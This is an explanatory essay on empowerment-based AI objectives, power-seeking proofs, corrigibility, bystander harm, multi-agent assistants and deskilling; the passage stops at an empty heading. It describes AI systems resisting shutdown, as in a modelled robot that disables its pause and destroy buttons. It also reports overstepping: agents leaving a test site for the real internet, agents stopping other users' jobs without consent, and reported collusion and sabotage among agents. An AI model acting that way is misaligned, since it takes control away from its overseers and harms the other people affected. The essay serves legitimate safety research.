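Almost any goal gives a machine some reason to avoid shutdown, since it can do little towards the goal once it is off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can go left, where it shuts down for good, or right, where it can settle in either of two rooms. A reward function gives each of these three outcomes a number. There are six ways to assign three different numbers, and shutdown gets the highest in two of them, so going right is best in the other four. With 99 rooms on the right, shutdown is best in one assignment in a hundred.

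The proof pairs each reward function that makes shutdown best with one that makes staying on best, by swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of the rooms. If there is more than one room, some reward functions that favour staying on are left unpaired.

Turner and colleagues define power similarly, as the average reward an agent could obtain across many reward functions if it acted perfectly. If every outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down gets 0.5 on average. One that can choose between two rooms gets 0.67, and one that can choose among 99 gets 0.99. In the video game Pac-Man, few reward functions resemble the game's usual score, but most still favour avoiding a nearby ghost, because dying leads to a single final screen while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes.

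The shutdown result assumes that the agent acts perfectly, sees the whole state of a finite world and cares about the distant future as much as the near future. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results beyond perfect agents, for instance to any whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. The result also holds only for "most" reward functions, counted as if designers picked them at random, and this limitation is harder to remove. Designers try to choose good ones, though Turner and colleagues warn that it may be hard to write one that doesn't reward seeking power.

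Human empowerment is one particular objective, so statistics about randomly chosen objectives can't settle how a machine pursuing it would behave. It differs from seeking power for oneself. A robot that maximised its own options would keep the only key to a storeroom, while one that maximised a person's options would hand over the key or open the door on request. But both robots have reason to avoid shutdown if the person relies on them.

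### Measuring an agent's own control

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates how much control language model agents have while they browse websites and use software tools. The method compares two predictions of what happens later, one that uses the agent's latest action and one that doesn't, much as ESR does for a person's actions.

In one test, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could do administrative tasks on a shopping site. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation. The estimator had no input marking logins as important, so the same method might flag an agent gaining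 access its operators hadn't intended. The test isn't evidence that GPT-4o seeks power, because the tasks required it to log in.

The score can mislead. On a customer-service test, smaller models scored higher than a larger one because they invented invalid commands and the varied error messages counted as control. On another test, one model left the test site for the real internet in 40 per cent of its runs, which raised its score even though it failed the tasks. Song and colleagues treat this as a distortion when measuring ability, but it would matter to anyone monitoring an agent for unwanted power. They also acknowledge that the measure misses influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, which would include talking a person out of pressing the off switch.

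### Three quantities for one robot

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes that a robot should raise three quantities together. This would replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which robots protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Those laws depend on words such as "harm", which are very hard to define for a machine.

| Quantity | What it measures | Behaviour it should produce |
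|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | How far the person's actions affect what the person perceives | Protecting the person and clearing their way |
| Transfer empowerment | How far the person's actions affect what the robot perceives | Staying within the person's reach and responding reliably |
| Robot empowerment | How far the robot's actions affect what the robot perceives | Keeping itself in working order |

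The robot has no reason to help a person unless its objective includes human empowerment. In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but can't damage the robot. A robot that counts the person's empowerment moves into the beam so that the person can pass. A robot that counts only the other two quantities could look after itself and react to the person's every gesture while leaving them stuck.

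Without transfer empowerment, the robot tends to drift away from the person. Once it is too far away for its position to affect the person, human empowerment gives it no reason to return. Its own empowerment gives it a reason to stay away, because people are unpredictable and, in the simulation, a safety mechanism switches the robot off whenever a person comes too close. In a related video game, a computer-controlled companion avoided standing where the player could shoot it until its designers programmed it to assume the player was friendly.

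Without robot empowerment, a robot that looks only a few steps ahead may let itself break and then be unable to help anyone. In the game, a companion that combined several kinds of empowerment first escaped death, while the player took minor damage, and then removed both enemies.

Transfer empowerment rises near the distance at which the robot shuts down, because there the person can stop it by taking a step, but the robot's own empowerment falls in the same area. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give each of these and human empowerment. A strict ranking doesn't work, because if human empowerment always came first, there would nearly always be some tiny gain to make in it, and the other two would hardly ever count.

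Salge and Polani suggest that human empowerment might be enough by itself if the robot looked far ahead, since it would find that it had to stay functional and responsive to be useful. This is plausible for a robot that people want to keep, but it leaves open what the robot would do if they wanted to get rid of it.

### A pause button and a destroy button

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* works through that case using goal-attainment power. A robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can enable or disable either. The person has y bits of power while the robot is active and x bits otherwise. Each enabled button adds 1 bit because the person can choose whether to press it. At each step, the robot expects the person to pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q.

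For most values of these numbers, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless pauses are too likely or cost the person too much power. The published condition for keeping the pause button is roughly

p × γ × (y − x) < 1

where γ is the robot's discount factor. The left side is the power the person can expect to lose through pausing, and the right side is the 1 bit that the button gives them.

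The proof appears to contain a slip. It raises the person's power to an exponent (y^α), but the paper's own definition of long-term power puts that power in the exponent (2^(αy)). If the two parameters that set the robot's dislike of uneven power are both 1, the corrected condition is

p × γ × (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1

With γ = 0.99, the robot keeps the pause button in these cases:

| Power the robot adds | Published condition | Corrected condition |
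|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Always | Always |
| 3 bits | p below 34% | p below 14% |
| 10 bits | p below 10% | p below 0.1% |

The corrected condition is stricter because the objective gives most weight to the moments when people have the least power. A robot that adds ten bits to a person's power multiplies the number of goals they can reliably attain by about a thousand, which may be modest for a highly capable AI. That robot would disable its pause button if it expected the person to use the button more than about once in a thousand steps.

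The destroy button does worse because its effect is permanent. Even a robot that added nothing else to a person's power would disable the button if it expected the person to press it more than about once in a hundred steps (or once in two hundred, with the correction). Pressing the button removes the person's choice about whether the robot exists, so the robot disables it to prevent that loss, even though this also stops the person from making the choice.

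Heitzig and Potham say that corrigibility emerges from their objective, but they acknowledge that the robot might sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. So corrigibility emerges only while the robot's model predicts that interruptions will be rare and do little harm. But people are most likely to try to stop the robot when it is misbehaving, which raises p and makes the robot more likely to resist. The robot also estimates y − x from its own model, so if that model greatly overstates how much the robot is helping, the robot will overestimate the loss from stopping.

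In one of Heitzig and Potham's proposed adjustments, designers could make the robot assume a small chance, at every step, of becoming corrupted and starting to minimise people's power. This might help, because it should give the robot a reason to keep an off switch that it couldn't later disable. They propose the adjustment as general protection against failure and don't apply it to the two buttons.

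Heitzig and Potham's objective also sets no limit on the robot's own power. In one of their examples, a robot does research and tells a person what it finds, but only the robot can understand some of the findings. If each discovery added 1 bit to the person's power and 5 bits to the robot's, then after ten discoveries the person would have gained 10 bits and the robot 50. This is a problem for correction, because whether somebody can stop a robot depends on how their power compares with the robot's. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether the robot's gain is a problem when the person's power is growing too.

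### Making human control the target

Another approach is to begin with what correction is for. Alex Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking results, argues that people want it because nobody can specify exactly what they value, and a mistake in an AI's goal shouldn't cost them the future. Turner proposes a standard called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal in the set,

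what the person attains with the AI on ≥ what they attain with it off

Under non-obstruction, each goal counts separately, so a gain on one can't make up for a loss on another. A robot that guaranteed people a doctor and made it impossible to get a lawyer could raise goal-attainment power, but it would obstruct anybody who wanted a lawyer. Accepting correction is a good way to be non-obstructive, because people can then steer the AI towards whatever they turn out to want. But an AI that left everyone better able to pursue their goals would also meet this standard, even if nobody could switch it off.

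Comparing what happens with an AI on and off can make a harmful AI count as non-obstructive. If another AI were about to kill everyone, an AI that killed everyone first would obstruct nobody. Non-obstruction also depends on what actually happens, which nobody knows when deciding whether to switch an AI on. Turner offers it as a way to analyse designs, but still recommends a working means of correction in practice. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) examine non-obstruction alongside shutdown instructability, a form of corrigibility in which the AI follows people's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. They prove that shutdown instructability leads to appropriate shutdown, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming the user.

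Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, would make human control the AI's only goal. The AI would empower a designated person or group, the principal, to understand, guide, change and stop it. It would protect itself only to remain available to the principal, and an order to shut down would override that immediately. The argument has four steps:

1. Human values are complicated, and an AI that learns them slightly wrong has reason to defend the version it learned.
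2. Corrigibility is a simpler idea, so training is more likely to get it right.
3. An AI that is roughly corrigible will help its principal to make it more so, and its errors will shrink.
4. Any further goal would give the AI something to protect from correction, so it should have no other.

The argument depends most on its third step, which has the least support. Potham and Harms call it a hypothesis and propose testing whether corrigibility persists as models grow. The step also requires the principal to notice what is wrong, which gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a reply to Harms, recommends reducing the concept to a minimum and solving that, rather than listing every property an ideal corrigible AI should have and deciding how to trade them off.

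Hudson (2025) describes a narrower method in *Corrigibility Transformation*. The method scores each action by how well the action would have served the AI's original goal if the AI had rejected any updates. The AI gains nothing by blocking an update, because the score already assumes that the update has no effect. In navigation puzzles and with language models writing code, systems trained this way accepted shutdown and new goals, and still performed well when no update came. The method should also remove the two-button robot's reason to disable its buttons, though it wouldn't obviously give the robot a reason to keep them working.

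### One principal and everyone else

An AI that is corrigible to one principal need not empower anybody else. Potham and Harms give examples in the material they would use to explain corrigibility to a model. If the principal orders the AI to throw away all the food in a pantry and it gives the usable tins to a food bank, it has failed to be corrigible, because it has served something other than the principal's control. An AI that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust has failed for the same reason.

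Potham and Harms propose limiting abuse by certifying principals, auditing how they use the AI and holding them legally responsible. They also want technical limits that block some harmful actions even when the principal orders them. These technical limits are hard to reconcile with giving the AI a single goal, because an AI that aims to respect them has a second goal to protect. If the limits are instead enforced from outside the AI, whoever controls them can overrule the principal.

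A principal could order the AI to help everyone, but could also withdraw that help at any time. Potham and Harms leave systems with several principals to later research. Heitzig and Potham's objective protects other people better because it counts everybody's power, but this also gives the robot grounds to refuse a pause. Suppose a hospital's director wants to pause a robot that a thousand patients rely on. The robot may keep running if it counts the patients' power, but if it obeys the director it will stop, even if the director's reason is bad.

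Which robot is safer depends on whether the machine or the director is more likely to be wrong. While nobody can reliably check an AI's estimate of the good it is doing, the robot that stops seems the better choice, provided the director isn't the only person who controls the button.

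## When empowering one person takes control from another

An assistant can take control away from people even when nobody has asked it to do anything that would hurt them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues put two simulated people and a robot in a small grid. The robot's user starts boxed into a corner. The other person is a bystander, meaning someone the assistant affects but does not serve, and can at first walk freely along a narrow hallway. The robot frees the user by pushing a box to a spot where it blocks the hallway.

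Both people could stand on the goal square at once, and each earned a reward for reaching it whatever the other did, so they weren't competing. The robot could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, because its objective gave the bystander's options no weight.

### Measuring the loss

Yang and colleagues define disempowerment as a fall in the bystander's effective empowerment, the information that their actions carry into the future, compared with what it would be under a reference assistant:

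disempowerment = bystander's total with the reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

Each total adds up the bystander's effective empowerment over time, with later moments counting for less.

Whether a robot counts as disempowering a bystander can depend on the baseline it is compared with. A robot that acts at random will sometimes move a box out of the bystander's way by accident. A trained robot that stops as soon as the user is free doesn't provide this accidental help, so by this comparison it can disempower the bystander through omission, without blocking anything. Compared with a robot that does nothing, stopping early doesn't disempower the bystander.

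A theorem gives conditions under which disempowerment must follow. It concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's total and lower the bystander's by at least δ, compared with what the reference assistant would have done. Let η be how many more of these actions the trained assistant takes than the reference does, with later ones discounted. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. Then

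disempowerment ≥ η × δ − ε

If an assistant takes three extra trade-off actions, each of which reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits, the total loss is at least 1.5 bits. If the assistant's other behaviour gives back at most 1 bit, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. The theorem can't be used to predict how often training will produce such actions, so finding that out requires training some assistants.

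### What the assistants learned

The first experiments used four hand-designed grids, each with a different kind of assistant.

| What the assistant could do | What it did |
|---|---|
| Push a box next to it | Helped the user less than the assistant that could also pull, but cost the bystander about as much |
| Push or pull a box next to it | Freed the user and left the box in the hallway |
| Move any box, without a body of its own | Reduced the bystander's control, although it could never stand in anyone's way |
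| Move any box, or freeze the bystander for four steps | Froze the bystander more and more often as training went on |

The bystander lost control in all four grids, whether the assistant maximised estimated empowerment, AvE's measure of spread, or either of two measures of choice from Franzmeyer. Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the push-and-pull grid by moving the goal and a key that each person had to collect first. The empowering assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the robot couldn't push the box.

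A later test on 400 generated five-by-five grids compared assistants that raised the user's empowerment with assistants that knew the user's goal and were trained to help the user reach it. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the empowerment objective led to disempowerment in 27 per cent of cases and the goal objective in 96 per cent.

A likely explanation is that the two people can't walk through each other. An assistant that knows the user's destination can freeze a bystander who might get in the way, with no penalty if the bystander then blocks another route. Freezing counts against an assistant that values every place the user might go, because a frozen bystander is one more obstacle. It can still score well under the empowerment objective when the bystander stops in a harmless spot, as in the hand-designed grid.

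An assistant's abilities alone don't determine how much harm it will do. The ability to freeze people was far more dangerous under one objective than under the other, and removing the ability to pull boxes made the robot less useful without making it much safer for the bystander.

These percentages don't estimate what would happen in a home or a hospital. The layout generator boxed the user in at the start and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the user had a lot to gain and the bystander had a lot to lose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that disempowerment needs a bottleneck, here a hallway only one person can use at a time. The simulated people also never spoke, whereas a real bystander would probably ask the robot to move the box.

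The assistant doesn't know how the two people behave, so it estimates their empowerment as if everyone moved at random. Yang and colleagues call the result a lower bound on effective empowerment. It is a lower bound on maximum empowerment, but it may exceed effective empowerment, which may be close to zero for predictable people who always take the shortest path. The bystander demonstrably lost room to move. In the hallway grid they also lost reward, which is better evidence that the blocked hallway mattered to them.

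### Counting the bystander too

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. Across all 106 layouts, the bystander earned significantly more reward and the user significantly less than when the assistant served only the user.

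Whether that is a failure depends on what the assistant is for. A person who buys a robot may reasonably expect it to put them first. But people may soon stop using an assistant that makes life hard for everyone else. Yang and colleagues cite Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who researches assistive robots. He argues that a patient's device won't be used regularly unless it also makes the caregiver's life much easier.

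A plain sum treats a bit as equally valuable whoever has it. Suppose the user has 3 bits and the bystander has 1. If an action raises the user to 5 and leaves the bystander with none, the sum increases from 4 to 5, so the joint objective favours the action even though the bystander can no longer affect anything. The joint assistant also needs to know what every bystander can do, which would be hard in a busy ward.

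### A total that favours the weakest

Heitzig and Potham's objective combines people's power differently. It starts from each person's goal-attainment power, in bits, and computes

P = −log₂ ( 2^(−ξ × first person's power) + 2^(−ξ × second person's power) + … )

The number ξ (xi), which is greater than zero, sets how strongly the total favours those with least. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give ¼ + ¼ = ½, so P is 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the sum is ⅛ + ½ and P is only 0.68. The robot therefore prefers the equal split, even though the two people can attain ten goals between them under the unequal split (eight and two) and only eight under the equal one (four each).

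*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives both this formula and the one for individual power from axioms. One axiom requires that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, as long as the stronger person remains at least as powerful as the other. Another requires that adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged, so people count for less and less as their power grows.

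When people have many options, a fairly small gain for one person can justify another's loss. Heitzig and Potham calculate, for example, that taking one option from a person with 100 would be justified if another person with 100 gained two, or if someone with 200 gained five.

The robot won't always divide things equally. If two patients need the same drug and half a dose does nothing, splitting a dose might leave each with 1 bit, for a P of 0. Giving the whole dose to one patient might raise that patient to 3 bits, for a P of 0.68. The formula favours treating one patient, but P is the same whichever patient gets the dose.

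### The last bit

A corollary concerns people who have almost nothing left. If one person's power falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain, however large, to k other people who have 1 bit each can make up for it, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1, which makes k equal to 1. Two people who each have a single yes-or-no choice then contribute ½ each, for a total of 1. If one of them loses that choice, that person's contribution rises to 1. The other person's contribution is always more than 0, so the total can't return to 1 however much power that person gains.

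The protection is weaker than it sounds. Two other people can outweigh the loss if each goes from 1 bit to more than 2, and a thousand others can outweigh it with gains of less than two-thousandths of a bit each. The protection also fails if the other person starts with nothing, because the robot may then take someone's last bit to give that person more than 1.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* concedes that this level of aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defends it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea from social choice theory that each person should be able to decide some matters for themselves. That idea is attractive because a person's last choice is often the one that lets them object, leave or call for help, and losing it puts them at the mercy of everyone else.

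But a right of that kind doesn't normally lapse just because a thousand other people would each benefit slightly. ξ would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last bit against gains to everybody else alive. Hardly anyone would accept that either, because the robot would then take a bit from each of eight billion people who had 4 to give someone with 1 bit another thousandth of a bit.

Even with ξ = 1, raising somebody from 0 bits to 0.1 counts for about twice as much as raising somebody else from 4 bits to 5. That might be right for a prisoner who gains a slim chance of release, but it is harder to defend for a patient in a deep coma if great effort would only slightly improve their chance of moving a finger. The formula uses ξ both to guarantee everyone a minimum and to divide what is left, and no value seems to do both well. A separate rule that the robot must never push anyone below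 some minimum would fit the idea of a right better, though it would offer no guidance when every available action pushes somebody below it.

### Who is on the list

The formula sums over a list of people that somebody has to choose. Every person with limited power adds to the sum, which lowers P. For two people with 2 bits each, P is 1, but if they have a child who also has 2 bits, P drops to 0.42, even if the parents lose no power. Taken literally, this objective would give a robot a reason to discourage births.

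Deaths pose a worse problem. Suppose one person has 3 bits, another has 1, and the second person dies. If the robot removes the dead from its list, P rises from 0.68 to 3. If it keeps them on the list with 0 bits, P falls to −0.17. The second rule is clearly better for a robot that might be able to prevent the death, but it keeps everybody who has ever died in the robot's model in the total. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* says only that questions of population and of who counts as human are likely to arise in very large settings, but they already arise with the two people in this example.

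A person can also be missing from the list because the robot has never detected them. If a robot runs a factory and its model covers only the factory grounds, no aggregation rule will protect a bystander who lives downstream.

### Prizes that only one person can win

Some goals, such as winning an election or being first in a queue, are positional, meaning one person can attain them only if others don't. A robot can't give everyone more power over such goals, and Heitzig and Potham's formula can reward it for rigging the contest.

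Suppose two people always compete for a prize and each wins half the time. Each can also attain one other goal for certain. With ζ = 2, the preference for reliability used earlier, each person's sum is 1 + ¼, which gives 0.32 bits of power, and P is −0.68. If the robot arranges for the same person always to win, that person has 1 bit, the other has 0, and P rises to −0.58. P rises because the formula rewards certainty more than it penalizes inequality. Raising ξ to 3 reverses the result, so the problem is partly one of tuning, but a designer would have to know to check for it.

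### People who would use power to hurt others

An assistant that counts only its user's power has no reason to withhold a weapon, unless using it would reduce the user's own options. The aggregate also counts other people's power, which gives the robot a reason to refuse. Suppose two people have 3 bits of power each, and one asks for a tool that would add 1 bit to their own power but that they might use to imprison the other, leaving the prisoner with 0 bits. If the robot minimises the expected value of the sum inside the formula, with ξ = 1, it should refuse when the chance of imprisonment is above about 7 per cent. If the tool could imprison ten such people at once, the threshold falls to about 0.7 per cent.

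That pattern is sensible, but it depends on how the robot estimates the chance of harm. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 design, the robot treats every goal on its list as equally likely, so the estimated danger depends largely on how many of those goals involve hurting somebody. The robot may therefore rate a person who has announced that they want to poison a neighbour as no more dangerous than a gardener buying weedkiller. Weighting goals by how likely a person is to hold them would help here even more than it does with locked doors, but the robot would then have to judge people's intentions.

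### An assistant each

All these calculations assume one machine that takes everyone into account, but most assistants aren't built that way. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, observe that existing systems implicitly serve one dominant user. The alternative is to give each person their own assistant and let the assistants sort out any conflicts, much as people hire their own lawyers.

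In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this arrangement with current language models in 77 scenarios where simulated users had to share something scarce. In some scenarios, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget, or programmers' agents had to get code merged before a deadline. In others, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, or personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. For each scenario, Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that could message one another.

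The single agent did better in all four settings. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models. For the computing budget and the code, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the displaced patient permanently losing theirs.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent each | Opus 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, shared agent |
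|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merging code | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the group bookings, one user in each scenario made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent followed it about twice as often as the teams did. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, other users' agents edited the order against the request at least once. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not yet reached its working context when it checked out.

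In the computing budget setting, agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A group can get more done, and score higher for its output, because some of its members have lost control over their own work.

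The same caution applies to the shared agent. Paliskara and colleagues measured finished jobs, kept appointments and honoured requests, not how much say each user had. When sixteen people depend on one agent to rank their jobs, someone whose jobs always come last has nobody acting for them. The results show that the shared agent usually served people better in these scenarios, but not that it left them with more control.

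Separate agents don't have to do worse, either. In the clinic, they improved greatly once every agent was told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information that came through another caller, and book before ending the call. Opus 5's teams rose to 95.3 per cent, well above the shared agent, though the shared agent didn't get the same instructions. For the computing budget, teams of four and eight outperformed the shared agent after the addition of a lead agent told to rank jobs by value. With group orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages made 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs succeed, compared with 45 per cent when they were simply run again.

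Most of these repairs need someone with authority over all the agents, who can write the clinic's procedure or appoint the lead. When agents meet on a public website, there may be no such person. The scenarios also allowed compromise, since one patient could move to another day and one researcher's job could wait. When the users' aims are incompatible, the agents may do worse than fail to coordinate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents.

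## Skill, dependence and influence on the person's judgement

Empowerment and goal-attainment power both measure what a person could do while the assistant is working. If the assistant breaks or its maker withdraws it, the person loses part of that ability. They may then be able to do less alone than they could before they had the assistant.

### Borrowed ability

Suppose a person can walk to eight rooms, and a robot can carry them to any of 64. After a year of riding everywhere, they can walk to only four.

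| | First day with the robot | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Power with the robot | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| Power without it | 3 bits | 2 bits |

With the robot present, the person's measured empowerment is 6 bits on both dates. That figure includes the robot's ability as if it were the person's own, so it doesn't reflect the one bit the person has lost.

Switching the robot off would reveal the person's loss of ability only to somebody who knew what the person could do before. Doing so reduces the person's empowerment by 3 bits on the first day and by 4 bits a year later. Someone who compared only "on" with "off" would conclude that the robot had become more useful, when the person had become weaker. A fairer comparison is with a similar person who never had a robot.

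Measuring the person's power with the robot present also hides improvement. If the robot had spent the year teaching the person to climb stairs, and they could now walk to sixteen rooms, their power with the robot would still be 6 bits. A robot trained to increase that number would get no reward for teaching the person anything it can do itself.

### Planning to break down

Heitzig and Potham propose a remedy in an appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Designers would give the robot a world model in which, at every step, it might become "defunct" and do nothing, either for a while or for good. (In the version described in the paper's conclusion, it acts at random instead.) The robot would try to keep people's power high in those futures too, so it would have to consider what they can do without its help.

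The robot must plan with a chance of failure above 1 − γ per step, where γ is its discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is more than 1 per cent. If failures are permanent, the robot then plans as if it will be out of action for at least about half of the future it cares about. People would not keep a machine that failed this often, but the figure is meant to change the robot's behaviour.

The effect can be very strong. Suppose the robot could keep the person's unaided power at 3 bits instead of 2 by carrying them less. Heitzig and Potham's formula, with the parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty set to 1, gives the values in the table for how far the robot would let the person's power fall while the robot is working.

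| Assumed chance of permanent failure per step | Lowest power with the robot that it would accept |
|---|---|
| None | 6 bits |
| 0.1 per cent | 5.2 bits |
| 1 per cent | 2.8 bits |

At a breakdown rate of 1 per cent, the robot would accept leaving the person with less power while it is working than after it broke. This is because the formula gives most weight to the times when people have least power, and the robot expects many such times. A rate of 0.1 per cent gives a more sensible trade-off, but it fails Heitzig and Potham's condition. Whoever sets the rate decides how much convenience a person should give up for independence. Someone recovering from a stroke might want a high rate, but someone with a permanent spinal injury would get little from it.

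The adjustment still gives some credit for help that has to continue, such as steering a wheelchair, whereas a score taken only after the robot had gone would give none.

Under the adjustment for a robot that might become corrupted, also detailed in the appendix, designers would reverse the sign of the long-term score when the corruption begins and the sign of people's power from then on. A healthy robot should then avoid arrangements that a corrupted one could exploit, such as holding the only key to the food store.

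Taken literally, the sign reversals don't produce this incentive. The formula adds up shortfalls over time, so with γ = 0.99, a person who stays at 3 bits indefinitely has a long-term score of about −3.6. If a corrupted robot leaves the same person at 3 bits, the score after the reversals is +9.6. The robot has very little reason to guard against corruption, because being corrupted raises the score for the same life by about 13 bits. Removing the effect of duration before reversing the sign would probably fix this.

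Neither adjustment protects skills unless the robot's model of the person includes skills that grow with practice and fade without it. A robot that assumed skills were fixed would predict that carrying someone for a year would do them no harm. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to teach people useful skills, but they call this an intuition.

### Taking the AI away

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 people who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and randomly gave half an AI chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Both groups had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

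All 26 people with the AI assistant finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. The average time taken didn't differ significantly. But on the quiz, which was taken without the assistant, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). That is 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper reports 17 per cent.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The median person with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the median person without it. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught people how the library worked. This explanation is plausible, and the gap is worrying if the programmer's remaining job is to find mistakes in AI-written code.

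Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of them by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
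| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The differences are large, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. Somebody who asks how a library works may be keener to learn, and might have done well on the quiz however they used the assistant. The experiment randomised access to AI, so only the overall difference between people with and without it is good evidence of cause and effect.

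More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, described them as "mostly junior". People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The study covered about an hour's work on a library that nobody needed for their job. It also found that people failed to gain a new skill, not that they lost one they already had.

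*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their notes and textbook. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. In the exam that followed, which students took without AI, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had only books. Students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those with books, so almost none of their gain in practice carried over to the exam.

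*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of experts losing a skill. At four centres in Poland, experienced doctors began using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before that, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. A fall of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients. But the study compared two periods and was not an experiment, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

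According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), researchers running controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI can improve people's immediate results while their later unaided ability stays flat or falls, though the outcome varies substantially with how the interaction is designed. The Turkish results fit this fairly well, since the tutor avoided the harm without improving exam scores.

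Developers' usage records can't show how much people are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* explains that these records cover deployment at huge scale but mostly show people using skills they already have. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only in small groups. An assistant trained on its own usage data would have plenty of information about people's power with the AI but almost none about their power without it.

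### Skills people can do without

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, to judge things by their own values or to act on those values. For example, they don't think someone who has GPS is disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

That seems right for most drivers. They can check GPS against road signs and ask for directions if it fails. It is less true of a ship's officer in the middle of an ocean. The United States Naval Academy brought back lessons in celestial navigation in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt GPS.

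The argument is therefore strongest when the machine is reliable, its mistakes are easy to notice without the old skill, and its failure would do little damage. It is weak for the doctors in Poland, because an AI that marks adenomas still misses some, and a doctor whose skill at spotting them has declined is less likely to find those. It is also weak for programmers who have to check AI-written code, although that could change if other software became better than they are at checking it.

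A society can keep a skill that only some of its members have. A ship, for example, needs only one officer who can use a sextant. But somebody has to pay for that officer's practice, and a business that needs the skill once in ten years has little reason to. An assistant serving one person at a time would also miss this problem, because each person could sensibly give up a skill, assuming that others would keep it.

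People may also want a skill for its own sake. A machine that plays a piece for someone learning the piano doesn't teach them to play it. The assistant can usually ask whether a person wants to learn or wants the result. Withholding help from someone who wants the result would be paternalistic.

### Beliefs and choices

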